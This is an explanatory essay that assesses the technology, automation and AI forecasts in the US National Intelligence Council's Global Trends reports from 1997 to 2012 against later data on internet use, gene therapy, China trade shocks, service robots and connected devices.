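# Technology, automation and AI in the US National Intelligence Council's Global Trends reports, 1997–2017

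## The series and its first two reports, 1997 and 2000: the internet and biotechnology

The National Intelligence Council (NIC) produces long-range analysis for the US government and oversees the joint written estimates of American intelligence agencies, most of which are secret. Between 1997 and 2017 it also released six public reports, the Global Trends series, on how the world might look 10 to 20 years later. They were intended mainly for senior officials. John Gannon, who chaired the council in 2000, wrote in the preface to *Global Trends 2015* (2000) that the aim was to get policymakers to think "beyond their inboxes". The foreword to the seventh edition, *Global Trends* (2021), describes the series as a framework for policymakers early in each administration. It adds that the text gives the council's own perspective, not the agencies' coordinated view or US policy.

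| Report | Published | Horizon year |
|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2010* | 1997 | 2010 |
| *Global Trends 2015* | 2000 | 2015 |
| *Mapping the Global Future* | 2004 | 2020 |
| *Global Trends 2025* | 2008 | 2025 |
| *Global Trends 2030* | 2012 | 2030 |
| *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* | 2017 | 2035 |

The 2021 edition looks ahead to 2040 and may be the last. On August 20, 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the NIC's parent body, announced a reorganization that eliminates the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the reports (ODNI, 2025). Officials allege in ODNI's *Fact Sheet* that the group's draft of a 2025 edition broke analytic standards to promote a political agenda.

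Judging the NIC's accuracy requires separating its projections, written with "will", from possibilities, hedged with "could" or "holds the prospect of". The reports also contain scenarios, which are fictional but plausible futures used to explore what might happen. In one scenario from 2000, technology spreads fast and helps poor countries; in another, it spreads slowly and mostly serves terrorists and criminals. The council didn't offer either as a forecast, so neither can be judged right or wrong.

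A fair check of the remaining judgments covers direction (what would change), timing (by when) and mechanism (through what cause). The deadline is usually the horizon year, the year for which a report makes its forecasts. A judgment can be right on one of these criteria and wrong on another. For example, a prediction in 2000 that billions of people would get online by satellite would have been right about how many people but wrong about how they would connect.

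### Global Trends 2010

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2010* (1997) grew out of conferences at the National Defense University in the fall of 1996, where academics, journalists, business people and officials discussed the main forces at work in the world. The council circulated the report to a limited readership in February 1997 and reissued it for the public in November.

The report presented the most likely consequences of trends already under way. The participants discussed alternative scenarios, but the council did not try to list them or to forecast surprises. It wrote that "genuine discontinuities" are rare, and it expected smaller changes to add up.

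The weakness of this approach soon became clear. In the November edition, the council wrote that the economic trends of 1997 had supported its judgments, including that East Asia would keep growing. But Thailand's currency had collapsed in July, and South Korea asked the International Monetary Fund for a rescue in November. Three years later, the council acknowledged in *Global Trends 2015* that it had not foreseen the Asian financial crisis.

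The report covers six trends: population, growth in per capita income, food, communications, energy, and military technology and deterrence. Most of them involve technology. The council expected genetic engineering to bring about "a fourth agricultural revolution" by 2010, better solar cells to do little to reduce the world's reliance on fossil fuels, and precision-guided weapons to keep the United States ahead of any conventional opponent.

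The report covers the communications trend in a single paragraph. Communications technology would become cheap enough for most countries to connect to the "global information infrastructure", a 1990s term for the world's linked data networks. Optical fiber would add enormous capacity. Businesses would use the new links to organize themselves globally, and governments would benefit from the businesses' success. But the links would also "thwart government efforts to control the flow of information" and in some cases undermine the governments' authority.

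The council's forecast about cost and capacity came true on time. East Africa, one of the last populous regions to depend on satellite links, got its first undersea fiber cables in 2009. But the forecast was modest, because it concerned whether countries could afford a connection, not how many of their people would have one. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that about 30 percent of the world's population was online in 2010. The council's claim about governments was bolder, and its outcome is clearer for China, which the council singled out in its next report.

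*Global Trends 2010* contains nothing on robots, automation or artificial intelligence. Its concerns about work are the number and age of workers, with too few in Europe, where the population is aging, and too many unemployed young people in the Middle East.

### Global Trends 2015

By December 2000 the council had come to see technology as more important. Its second report made science and technology one of seven "drivers", the series' term for forces that the analysts expect to shape the future. In a box on how its assessments had changed, the council wrote that information technology would have much greater influence than it had allowed for in 1997, and that biotechnology and other technologies now carried "much more weight". Between the two reports, it had defended the first to audiences who challenged it and had consulted more technical experts, including at two RAND conferences on the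 information revolution and a symposium on future threat technologies. The council also reasoned that, because few people in 1985 had predicted what information technology would do, the next 15 years would probably bring further leaps.

The council expected information technology, biotechnology, materials science and nanotechnology to merge and reinforce one another, an idea it developed in its 2004 report as convergence. It also expected older technology to move "sidewise" to new uses and new users. This worried the council because old missile designs would spread in the same way as old computer chips.

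Global Trends 2015, published in 2000, predicted that new information technology would spread quickly, in the countryside as well as in cities, because equipment would get cheaper while demand rose. Local and economic elites would adopt new devices first, and this alone would have large effects. Internet access held "the prospect of universal wireless connectivity" through hand-held devices and large numbers of cheap satellites in low orbits. Such satellites looked commercially risky at the time, because Iridium, which had put 66 of them into low orbit to carry telephone calls, had gone bankrupt in 1999. The council thought that some countries would gain little from the technology, while China would lead the developing world in using it. Beijing's capacity to control what people read and wrote would probably be "sharply reduced".

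The council expected the biotechnology revolution to be "in full swing" by 2015. Doctors would use genetic profiles to diagnose disease and choose drugs. Surgeons would have better artificial organs, retinal implants and ways to bypass damaged nerves. Drugs would cure some long-standing diseases and counter antibiotic resistance, and genetic modification would cure some inherited diseases. Most of these treatments would stay expensive and would reach mainly the West and rich people elsewhere, but the council saw great potential for genetically modified crops to improve the nutrition of the poor.

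New materials would be able to sense and respond to their surroundings. Nanotechnology, the design of matter at the scale of molecules, would change how people make almost everything. The only nanotechnology forecast with a date was that quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that glow in precise colors, "could by 2015 revolutionize" the labeling of chemicals in medical and biological tests. Laboratories do use them for this, but by 2015 they were better known for their use in television screens.

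The council had fairly high confidence in its judgments on population and natural resources, which were extrapolations. It considered its judgments on technology "more speculative" because they depended on what societies and governments would decide. It again listed science and technology among its key uncertainties, and called what it did not know about the subject "staggering".

The distinction is sensible, but it did not work as cleanly as the council hoped, because demographic forecasts can also depend on medicine and politics. World population in 2015 was close to the 7.2 billion the council had projected, but its projection for South Africa was far off. The council expected AIDS to reduce the country's population from 43.4 million to 38.7 million. Instead, it grew to about 55 million, partly because cheap antiretroviral drugs became available and the government, after long resistance,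 distributed them.

The council wrote that the global economy and technological change would "inevitably place an increasing premium" on skilled labor. Because countries and social groups would acquire skills at different speeds, incomes would grow more unequal. In this passage the council worried about a shortage of workers and did not mention labor displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to machines. Europe and Japan would need more than 110 million new workers by 2015 to keep the ratio of workers to retirees where it was. For Japan, the council considered enticing Japanese people home from abroad, widening opportunities for women, and investing elsewhere in Asia. It did not consider using industrial robots, though Japan had more of them than any other country at the time.

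The science and technology section has no entry for robots or artificial intelligence either. Unmanned aircraft appear elsewhere in the report, in a list of ways to deliver chemical and biological weapons.

### The RAND study

Robots did come up in a technology survey that the council commissioned for the 2000 report from RAND, a nonprofit research institution. The survey, *The Global Technology Revolution* (Anton, Silberglitt and Schneider, 2001), covered biotechnology, materials and nanotechnology. RAND covered information technology in separate studies.

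Anton and colleagues called their work a foresight, meaning a look at trends and possible developments that does not commit to one future or timetable. They gathered existing outlooks, found many of them "optimistic and visionary", and tried to correct for this by describing obstacles and giving ranges. They separately listed "wild cards", technologies that would matter a great deal if they worked but probably would not work by 2015. These included quantum computers and molecular manufacturing, the assembly of objects atom by atom.

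The team mentioned robots in one sentence of its passage on smart materials. It wrote that better power sources, sensors and moving parts could make possible "new and more sophisticated classes of robots and remotely guided vehicles", perhaps modeled on animals. The sentence covers only hardware and doesn't mention the software needed to run the robots.

Anton and colleagues expected high turnover among industries as new technologies replaced old ones. They expected workers to train throughout their working lives, and thought those unwilling or unable to retrain might fall behind. This is closer to a theory of how technology hurts workers than anything in the council's passage on skills, where the unskilled merely earn less. But the study attributes the harm to the decline of whole industries and does not describe machines taking over particular tasks.

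The council also dropped some of the RAND study's caution when it summarized the study in *Global Trends 2015*. Anton and colleagues quoted the promise, in a White House proposal for nanotechnology research, of control over the "fundamental building blocks of all physical things". They gave it as an example of scientists' optimism. *Global Trends 2015* repeats nearly the same sentences without quotation marks, as the council's own judgment. The RAND team wrote that quantum dots could "begin to revolutionize" chemical labeling by 2015, and the council left out "begin to". The RAND team also warned that gene therapies, which treat a disease by adding or changing genes in a patient's cells, "may not mature by 2015", but the council listed cures for genetic diseases among the most significant developments it expected by that year.

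### How the forecasts turned out

Roughly 400 million people used the internet in 2000, about 6.5 percent of the world's population. In 2015 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimated the number at 3.2 billion, or 43 percent. ITU (2026) puts it at 6.3 billion, or 76 percent. The council was right that internet use would grow and that falling prices would drive the growth. Its forecast was too early if "universal" is taken literally, since most people were still offline in 2015, the year it was forecasting.

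It was also right that some people would be left out. Wang Qibing (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports the International Telecommunication Union's figures for 2026. They show that 93 percent of people are online in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. The share is 82 percent in towns and cities and 63 percent in rural areas.

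The council was less accurate about the Middle East, where it expected the internet to remain "confined to a small elite". By 2015 more than a third of people in the Arab states were using it. But in the same report the council named "the sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" as a development that might upset its expectations for the region. The Arab uprisings of 2011, which protesters organized partly through Facebook, fit that description well. The council deserves some credit for this, though less than for a projection, because it gave no probability or date.

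The council was right about hand-held devices, but it expected satellites to provide the connections that mobile networks ended up providing. In 2015 people's phones reached the internet through masts on the ground, and no company was selling consumers broadband from low orbit. 3G networks covered 69 percent of the world's population that year; Wang reports 97 percent for 2026. Satellite broadband began to work commercially some 20 years after the council described it. SpaceX announced its Starlink project in January 2015, launched the first large batch of satellites in 2019, and had more than 9 million customers by the end of 2025, or about one for every 700 internet users. The true share is higher because one subscription can serve a household or a ship, but satellites remain a supplement for places that masts and cables do not reach.

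The forecast failed most clearly in China. The council correctly expected the country to adopt the internet. Official figures show 22.5 million users at the end of 2000, 688 million at the end of 2015 and 1.1 billion at the end of 2024. But control of content did not weaken as the number of users grew. Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' liberties, ranked China last of 65 countries for internet freedom in 2015. In 2024 China tied with Myanmar for last place among 72 countries, with 9 points out of 100.

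Many people made the same mistake, including Bill Clinton, who joked in March 2000 that controlling the internet in China would be like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. Like the council in its two reports, he reasoned that more connections would give information more paths than any censor could watch. But the Chinese government filters traffic at the few gateways that link the country to the rest of the world, and it holds domestic companies responsible for what their users post. In 2009 it blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and Chinese services that obey the censors replaced them. The council was wrong about the mechanism, so a longer horizon would not have made the forecast right. It was much more accurate elsewhere in *Global Trends 2015*, where it wrote that governments everywhere would face demands to spread information technology and to control its "harmful" effects at the same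 time.

The RAND team's caution about gene therapy was justified. European regulators licensed their first gene therapy in 2012, for a rare inherited disorder of fat metabolism. It cost about a million euros, hardly anyone bought it, and the company let the license lapse in 2017. Also in 2017, American regulators approved their first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness. In 2023 they approved two for sickle cell disease, each priced above $2 million. The council was right about the direction but a few years off on the timing. It also correctly expected such treatments to be expensive and to go mainly to rich countries.

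Genetically modified crops spread about when the council expected, but mostly without the better nutrition it hoped they would bring. Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000, about 180 million in 2015 and a little over 200 million in 2023. Nearly all of these crops are soybeans, maize, cotton and canola that resist insects or tolerate weedkiller, traits that help the farmer but do not make the food more nourishing. Some poor farmers have earned more from insect-resistant cotton and may have eaten better as a result. Golden rice, which makes a precursor of vitamin A, came closest to the council's hope. Its inventors first described it in January 2000, but no country had approved it for farming by 2015. The Philippines did so in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

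## 2004 and 2008: converging technologies, outsourcing and service robots

In the preface to *Global Trends 2025* (2008), Thomas Fingar, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, wrote that the first two reports in the series had relied mostly on American experts. For the third, *Mapping the Global Future* (2004), the council consulted more widely, holding six seminars on five continents. *Mapping the Global Future* looked ahead to 2020 and treated globalization as the force that would shape all the others. In that report, technology mattered mainly because it could spread across borders and let work move across them too.

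### Mapping the Global Future

In 2004 the council outlined how convergence, the merging of information technology, biotechnology, materials science and nanotechnology, would work. New materials would contain tiny sensors made with nanotechnology, and information technology would use their readings. The resulting devices would improve health and security, change how companies operate, and reduce privacy.

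A continuous glucose monitor fits this description. A person with diabetes wears a patch with a thin filament that sits under the skin. An enzyme on the filament reacts with glucose, a sensor measures the resulting current, and a transmitter sends the result to a phone or handheld reader. Abbott began selling one in Europe in 2014, and millions of people now use them.

But convergence is too broad an idea to test properly, because many modern products combine at least two of the four fields and the council did not specify which combinations would matter most. The fields also contributed less equally than "convergence" implies, since much of the progress came from computing. In November 2020, for example, DeepMind's AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them.

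RAND looked at the idea in more detail in *The Global Technology Revolution 2020* (2006), which the council sponsored. Richard Silberglitt, Philip Antón and colleagues worked on it from June 2004 to August 2005, finishing eight months after the council published the report it was supposed to inform. As in RAND's 2001 survey, they offered foresights rather than forecasts. They judged separately whether an application would be technically feasible by 2020 and whether people would adopt it widely. They also examined ten factors that could help or hinder adoption, including cost, privacy, literacy and stable government. None of the 16 applications they discuss individually is a robot. The 16 include cheap solar power, wearable computers and radio tags on products, all of which were on the market by 2020.

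The council's main claim about technology in 2004 was that globalization would most benefit the countries that could obtain and apply new technology, whoever had invented it. Poor countries with good government, universal education and market reforms might skip whole stages of development, while those without them would fall further behind. The council thought that China and India were well placed to become technology leaders, and that Europe risked slipping behind Asia in some fields.

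Kenya is a good example of a country adopting technology it did not invent. The British company Vodafone developed M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message, and its Kenyan affiliate launched it in 2007. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 2 percent of Kenyan households out of poverty. The council was also right about China, but it was too quick to group China with India. China's income per person was about two and a half times India's in 2004 and more than five times in 2020.

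The council discussed biotechnology under the title "Panacea and Weapon". It thought new treatments could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and some kind of antiviral barrier might slow the spread of HIV. But it also expected more people to learn enough biology to misuse it. Defenders would have to prepare for every method of attack, although an attacker would need only one. The council saw a risk that new agents would be designed to attack people, animals or crops over the following 10 to 20 years.

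The barrier against HIV first came as a daily preventive pill, which American regulators approved in 2012, but many people at risk found it hard to take every day. In 2025 the regulators approved lenacapavir as a preventive injection that lasts six months. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the more than 2,000 young women who received it caught the virus. The warning about weapons has held up as a judgment about capability. In 2018 Canadian virologists reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered from a company for about $100,000. Nobody is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack with an engineered germ by 2020, but the council had warned only that one was possible.

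One of the council's best technology forecasts in 2004, made in only part of a sentence, was that language translation technology would spread and make business, social and even political relationships across borders easier. It was right about the direction, timing and mechanism. Google launched its translation service in 2006 and improved it greatly in 2016 by switching to neural networks, programs that learn from examples. By then the service had more than 500 million users. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu, estimated that when the online marketplace eBay introduced better machine translation for buyers in Latin America, exports through the site rose by 10.9 percent as a result.

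### Outsourcing and jobs

The council argued that as China, India and other developing countries joined the world economy, hundreds of millions of working-age adults would enter what was becoming a single labor market. They would work for low wages, and a growing share of them would be well educated. Technology was also increasing the number of jobs that could move between countries. The middle classes of rich countries would therefore have to change jobs more often and retrain, and wages in some occupations would grow more slowly.

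The council did not think this would reduce the total number of jobs in rich countries, as long as growth stayed strong and labor markets flexible. It warned that the same pressures could lead to protectionism in a global recession. It also wrote that technological change and domestic competition would keep causing more job turnover than foreign competition. The council mentioned this only in passing and focused on outsourcing, but technology deserved the longer discussion if it was the larger cause.

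The best-known test of the argument is *The China Syndrome* (2013), in which the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 local labor markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some specialized in products that China was beginning to export, such as furniture and toys. Imports might also have risen because Americans wanted more of a product, so the economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China. The more exposed places lost more manufacturing jobs and had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labor force. Chinese competition accounted for about a quarter of the national decline in manufacturing employment. In a later paper with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, the three estimated that the country lost between 2.0 and 2.4 million jobs to this competition from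 1999 to 2011.

Whether the council was right about net job loss depends on whether one looks at the whole country or at particular places. American payrolls grew from about 133 million jobs at the end of 2004 to 152 million in February 2020, just before the pandemic. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu (2019) found that jobs created by growth in American exports had offset much of the loss to Chinese imports. But the gains and losses fell on different places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) that the surge in imports had leveled off around 2010 but that employment rates in the worst-hit places were still depressed in 2019.

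*Places versus People*, a 2025 follow-up by the same three economists with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, used records that follow individual workers. The number of jobs in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. Most went to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, often in lower-paid services such as health care, retail and hospitality. Former factory workers mostly did not switch industries, and people became less likely to move away. This is a serious problem for the council's argument, which relied on workers retraining and finding new jobs.

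The council also misjudged which workers were most at risk. It focused on middle-class professionals, at a time when American newspapers often ran stories about call centers and programmers in Bangalore. India did gain millions of such jobs, but the number of Americans in computer and mathematical occupations also rose, from about 2.9 million in 2004 to more than 5 million in 2023. Imported goods hurt American workers more than outsourced services did, and factory workers without a college degree were hurt most.

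In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), Autor, Dorn and Hanson also compared the effects of trade and technology on jobs. Places that faced more Chinese competition lost jobs overall. In places with many routine tasks, which computers can take over, total employment did not fall, but jobs shifted from the middle of the pay scale to the top and bottom. So the council's remark about turnover is compatible with the evidence, since many people can change occupations without total employment falling. Its emphasis on foreign competition was also more defensible than it looks, at least for the period before 2010. The protectionism came too, though not in the way the council had described. The United States raised tariffs on China in 2018, when unemployment was about 4 percent.

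### Global Trends 2025

The 2008 report's chapter on energy, food and water has a two-page table of nine technologies. Oil had reached a record $147 a barrel that July, and four of the nine are ways to supply energy or clean water.

Six of the nine come from the National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), which SRI Consulting Business Intelligence prepared for the project. SRI's analysts started with 102 candidates, grouped and screened them, and chose the six most likely to strengthen or weaken American power by 2025. They defined a disruptive technology as one that could noticeably change US geopolitical, military or economic power or social cohesion, even temporarily. The six were treatments for aging, energy storage, biofuels, clean coal, service robots and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network). The council added clean water, devices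 that increase human strength, and ways to improve human thinking.

The table grades these breakthroughs as probable, possible or plausible by 2025. According to a footnote, the grades refer to development and first deployment, and full deployment may come much later. A technology could therefore meet the deadline with a few expensive early models.

The table also contains the series' first substantial discussion of machines replacing workers. The council wrote that networked objects would reduce dependence on human labor in supply chains, that strength-boosting devices would let fewer people do the same task, and that service robots could disrupt the market for unskilled work.

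### Service robots

The council defined a service robot as a robot or unmanned vehicle used outside manufacturing. A person might control it remotely, supervise it, or leave it to operate alone. The council expected demand from armed forces, aging populations that needed care, and employers who wanted to spend less on service labor.

SRI thought that most of the parts for such robots either existed already or would exist by 2025, including sensors, motors and power systems. The missing part was intelligence. Its analysts wrote that "truly intelligent robots are unlikely to emerge by 2025", and they named AI as the key barrier. They still expected a good deal from simpler machines:

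| Date | SRI's expectation in 2008 |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The world market for nonindustrial robots could reach $15 billion |
| 2025 | Unmanned military systems operate with much more autonomy |
| 2025 | Terrorists could be using unmanned systems |
| 2025 | Robots could work alongside people in elder care, above all in Japan and South Korea |
| 2025 | Chinese companies compete effectively in home and leisure robots |

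The analysts also wrote four scenarios, which combine fast or slow technical progress with strong or weak funding. In "Autonomous World", progress is fast and funding is strong, and robots replace skilled factory workers and cause unemployment. In "Niche Products", AI research stalls, and the American company iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, sells its home-robot business in 2015 because of Chinese competition. In "Quasi-Autonomy", AI makes little progress, but simple home robots still sell well. In "Lost Patience", AI advances too late to keep robot makers and their backers interested, and other products benefit instead.

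Outside these scenarios, SRI wrote that changes in domestic employment could hurt low-income service workers, but that robotics was unlikely to do much to help or harm the American economy. The council went further in its table, writing that widespread use of robots in homes could "disrupt unskilled labor markets and immigration patterns". It did not explain the link to immigration, but presumably it meant that rich countries, which recruit many of their cleaners and carers from abroad, would need fewer of them.

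Press coverage left out the council's conditions. Computerworld (2008) reported that, according to the council, robots "will be far enough along to take over low-skilled jobs" by 2025, and described a smiling machine at a restaurant counter asking customers whether they wanted fries. Many fast-food restaurants later automated this task with touchscreens and phone apps rather than robots.

Manufacturers sold roughly $6.8 billion worth of service robots in 2015, less than half of the $15 billion SRI had thought possible. In 2024 they sold almost 200,000 for professional use, about half of them for moving goods, and about 20 million for consumers, mostly to clean floors and mow lawns. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics Service Robots* (2025) describes mobile robots as a market that has grown for years and has more than 300 manufacturers. It lists restaurant delivery, laboratory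 and rescue robots as promising, but some of these products have yet to reach scale, and humanoid robots are in their first practical trials. Robots have done best where a company can arrange the building around them, as in Amazon's warehouses, which had a million robots by mid-2025.

Homes and hospitals are harder, and the council's expectation about immigration has so far failed there. Japan is the best place to test it, since SRI expected elder-care robots there first. The country had about 486,000 foreign workers in 2008 and 2.3 million in 2024, and in 2019 it created a visa whose holders can work in nursing care. Robots also did not clearly replace staff in the nursing homes that bought them. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), found that Japanese homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mainly on flexible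 contracts. The robots helped with lifting and monitoring, which made it easier to keep people in a tiring job.

SRI did better on security. It expected robots to affect military power more than any other element of national power. Islamic State fighters were dropping grenades from commercial drones by early 2017, and Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024 for its war with Russia. But many of these drones are cheap and remotely controlled, so they became important without the advanced autonomy SRI had emphasized. SRI also judged that the United States would probably remain the leader in military robots. That judgment is harder to defend now that mass production has become an advantage in the war and Chinese factories supply many of the world's drone parts.

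SRI's scenario was right about Chinese home robots. By 2024 the Chinese company Roborock was selling more robot vacuum cleaners than iRobot. In December 2025 iRobot filed for bankruptcy and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer, ten years after a similar event in the scenario.

### Networked objects and better brains

The council expected radio tags, small sensors and tiny built-in servers to let people locate, monitor and control "mundane objects" such as food packages, furniture and paper documents over the internet. The research company IoT Analytics put the number of connected devices at about 21 billion in 2025. That count excludes simple radio tags, of which manufacturers now ship more than 50 billion a year.

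The objects now connected are mostly different from those predicted, though. Cameras, meters, cars, speakers and watches are online. Clothes shops use radio tags to count stock, but most food packages still carry only a printed code, and furniture is rarely connected to anything. In one of SRI's scenarios, by 2017 shoppers walk out of most stores and pay automatically. Amazon opened a store of this kind to the public in 2018, using cameras and shelf sensors, and in 2024 began removing the system from its larger American supermarkets.

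SRI's warning about security was more accurate than its description of future shopping. It wrote that networked objects could spread security risks far more widely than the internet had. In October 2016, attackers used malware called Mirai to take over large numbers of cameras, video recorders and home routers. They directed traffic from these devices at a company that helps browsers find websites, making Twitter, Netflix and other services unreachable for hours.

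The council forecast drugs, implants, training software and wearable devices that would improve vision, hearing and memory, and it thought countries that adopted them early could gain economic and military advantages. The forecast has come true only in medicine, and no country has gained an advantage over another by improving its citizens' brains. About a million people have received cochlear implants, which provide partial hearing to people who lack it. Neuralink placed its first brain implant in a person in January 2024 and had about 20 users two years later, people with severe paralysis who use the implant to control a computer. The drug lecanemab, which American regulators approved in 2023, slows the decline of people with early Alzheimer's disease but does not make healthy people cleverer.

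### AI as a part of robots

The 2008 table has no separate entry for artificial intelligence. The council mentioned it twice, both times under service robots, once as a component that advanced robots might include and once, along with portable power, as a technical obstacle to deploying them.

This classification was reasonable in 2008, when the consumer products that people associated with AI were often robots or toys, and SRI was correct that robots lacked intelligence. But it tied the prospects of AI to those of motors, batteries and manufacturing costs, which improved much more slowly. It also directed attention to cleaners, carers and soldiers. AI spread to the public in the 2020s as software that writes, translates and programs, and it reached office workers before most cleaners.

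SRI listed ten developments that would show whether robots were developing as expected, including funding, standards, Chinese products and a toy robot that could do a useful job at home. None concerned progress in AI outside robotics, so an analyst who followed the list could have missed the breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 and the chatbots ten years later. The "Lost Patience" scenario comes closest to what happened, because in it AI moves from robotics into other products, though mainly vehicles and consumer electronics.

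The council had come closer in 2004, when it treated translation software as useful in itself. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, in a paper that tested it mainly on translation. By 2021, Global Trends listed AI and robotics as separate technologies.

The two are now coming together again, with AI as the source of progress in robots. SRI's barrier remains, but it is now more specific. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), the speed of further advances depends on good training data and on combining AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world. Chatbots could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but there is no comparable record of how people lift a patient or fold a shirt.

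## 2012: robots, driverless vehicles and 3D printing

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2030* (2012) opens with a review of the four earlier editions by outside academics, done at the council's request. The reviewers found that the reports had foreseen the direction of major changes, such as China's rise and Russia's decline, but tended "toward underestimation of the rates of change". They also wanted more coverage of America's role in the world, crises, ideology, indirect consequences, and the balance of power between governments and other organizations.

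The criticism that the council underestimated the speed of change fits its forecasts about China better than those about technology. Satellite internet and gene therapy both arrived later than the council had expected in 2000, and sales of service robots in 2015 were less than half of what its consultants had thought possible. If the council had predicted faster change in every area, these technology forecasts would have been less accurate.

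In its fifth report, the council gave technology its own section. It consulted scientists at NASA and the Department of Energy's laboratories, entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley, and Strategic Business Insights, which, under an earlier name, had produced the council's 2008 study of disruptive technologies.

### Technology as a game-changer

The council divided the forces shaping the world into megatrends, which would probably continue in any scenario, and game-changers, which it described as "critical variables whose trajectories are far less certain". The four megatrends were the growing power of individuals, the spread of power among countries and networks, demographic change, and rising demand for food, water and energy. New technologies were the fifth of six game-changers. The others were the global economy, governance, conflict, regional instability and the role of the United States.

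The council was uncertain whether technological breakthroughs would come in time to raise productivity and relieve the strains of population growth, urbanization and climate change. It therefore presented technology mainly as a possible solution. But its uncertainties and megatrends partly overlapped, because it also listed new communications and manufacturing technologies among the causes of individual empowerment, a megatrend it considered "virtually certain".

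*Global Trends 2030* divided the technologies into four groups: information, automation and manufacturing, resources, and health. The resource group included genetically modified crops, efficient irrigation, biofuels and solar power. The health group covered faster diagnosis and devices that restore or improve human abilities.

### Data, social networks and smart cities

By 2012 organizations were collecting data faster than they could use it. Large retailers, for example, combined shoppers' purchases with their credit histories, web browsing and social media posts to target advertisements. The council expected better software to help governments with economic problems, make predictions more accurate, and let people interact with computers more naturally. The danger was that authoritarian governments would use the same tools against their opponents. In democracies, fear of "an Orwellian surveillance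 state" might lead citizens to demand that governments restrict or dismantle the systems.

The fear gained a basis in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress ended that program in 2015, and the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, but governments and companies kept building larger systems for collecting data.

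The council expected social networks to help people organize outside official channels, as protesters had done in the Arab uprisings. Criminals could organize in the same way, and governments could use the networks to gather information on dissidents. Facebook then had nearly a billion users, and the council cautioned that its dominance was not guaranteed to last even five years. Facebook now has more than three billion. The council also thought that the leading networks of the future might be "anarchic collectives" with no company in charge, leaving governments nobody to negotiate with. The largest networks still belong to companies that governments can fine, sue or block.

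In 2000 the council had expected Beijing's control over information to weaken sharply. By 2012 it had learned from experience, and wrote that China and several other governments would probably restrict any service that threatened their control. They have since done so.

A smart city uses sensors, cameras and software to run its transport, power, water and emergency services as one system. The council expected such cities to waste less and offer a better life. It thought governments might spend up to $35 trillion on public works over two decades, most of it in developing countries. Planners building a city from scratch could install the best technology, but they could create "urban nightmares" if they did it badly. The main obstacles were cost and complexity.

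Saudi Arabia planned a new linear city, The Line, for 1.5 million residents by 2030. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials had cut that number to fewer than 300,000.

### Three kinds of machine

The council's judgments on automation and manufacturing covered robots, vehicles and 3D printers:

| Technology | Use in 2012 | Main obstacles | Expectation for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | Factories, the military, some hospitals and homes | Price; limited understanding of their surroundings | Some factories need no human labor; factory and service robots become more alike |
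| Remote and autonomous vehicles | The military, mining and exploration | Safety and reliability in populated areas | Drones routinely watch conflicts and borders; self-driving cars could start to reduce accidents and congestion |
| 3D printing | Models and prototypes, especially for cars and aircraft | Quality and cost of printed materials | Replaces some mass production, especially of high-value goods |

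The council counted more than 1.2 million industrial robots in daily use. It wrote that robots had better senses and mechanical abilities than people, which made them ideal for routine work. This was true of strength and precision but not of handling varied objects, and it seems inconsistent with the obstacles the council listed: robots still had trouble understanding the world around them, coping with surprises and dealing with people. For that reason the council expected care robots to perform only specialized tasks, and to matter most in Japan and South Korea. It was more cautious here than in its 2008 table, where it wrote that robots in homes could disrupt the market for unskilled labor.

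An autonomous vehicle measures its distance from nearby objects with radar or lasers, finds its position by satellite, and uses software to steer around obstacles. The self-driving cars on public roads in 2012 were test vehicles that still needed an attentive driver ready to take the wheel. The council thought such cars could eventually let people work during their commutes. It was more definite about farms, predicting that autonomous tractors would "probably" begin to take on a full range of jobs within five to ten years. It also warned that terrorists could use civilian drones to deliver explosives.

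A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, one layer of material at a time. It needs no molds or special tools, so the first copy costs about as much as the thousandth. This makes printing attractive for short production runs and for products that differ from customer to customer, such as medical implants. It offers less to a company making a million identical buckets, because the cost of one mold spread over a million buckets is tiny.

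The council acknowledged that a $500 printer made novelties and that one able to make high-quality metal parts might cost $1 million. But it imagined large numbers of "micro-factories", small workshops with modern equipment that would shorten supply chains. Poor countries might gain the most, because they could print goods instead of importing them. The passage does not mention weapons, but five months later an American law student published plans for a printed pistol.

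### Which workers would lose

The council expected the workforce in many rich countries to grow slowly or shrink as populations aged, so economic growth would have to come from higher productivity, which robots could help raise. By 2012 automation was one of the council's main answers to labor shortages, though it had not considered machines as an answer when it discussed Japan's shortage of workers in 2000.

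Automation would also change where companies made things. They had moved production to poorer countries largely because wages there were lower. If a robot could do the job for less than a foreign worker, companies would have less reason to go abroad, and they would also benefit from shorter supply chains. Factories might then return to rich countries, but most of the jobs would not. The council therefore wrote that automation could have much the same effect as outsourcing, making more low- and semi-skilled factory workers in rich countries redundant and increasing inequality there. It added that any transition might be "relatively slow".

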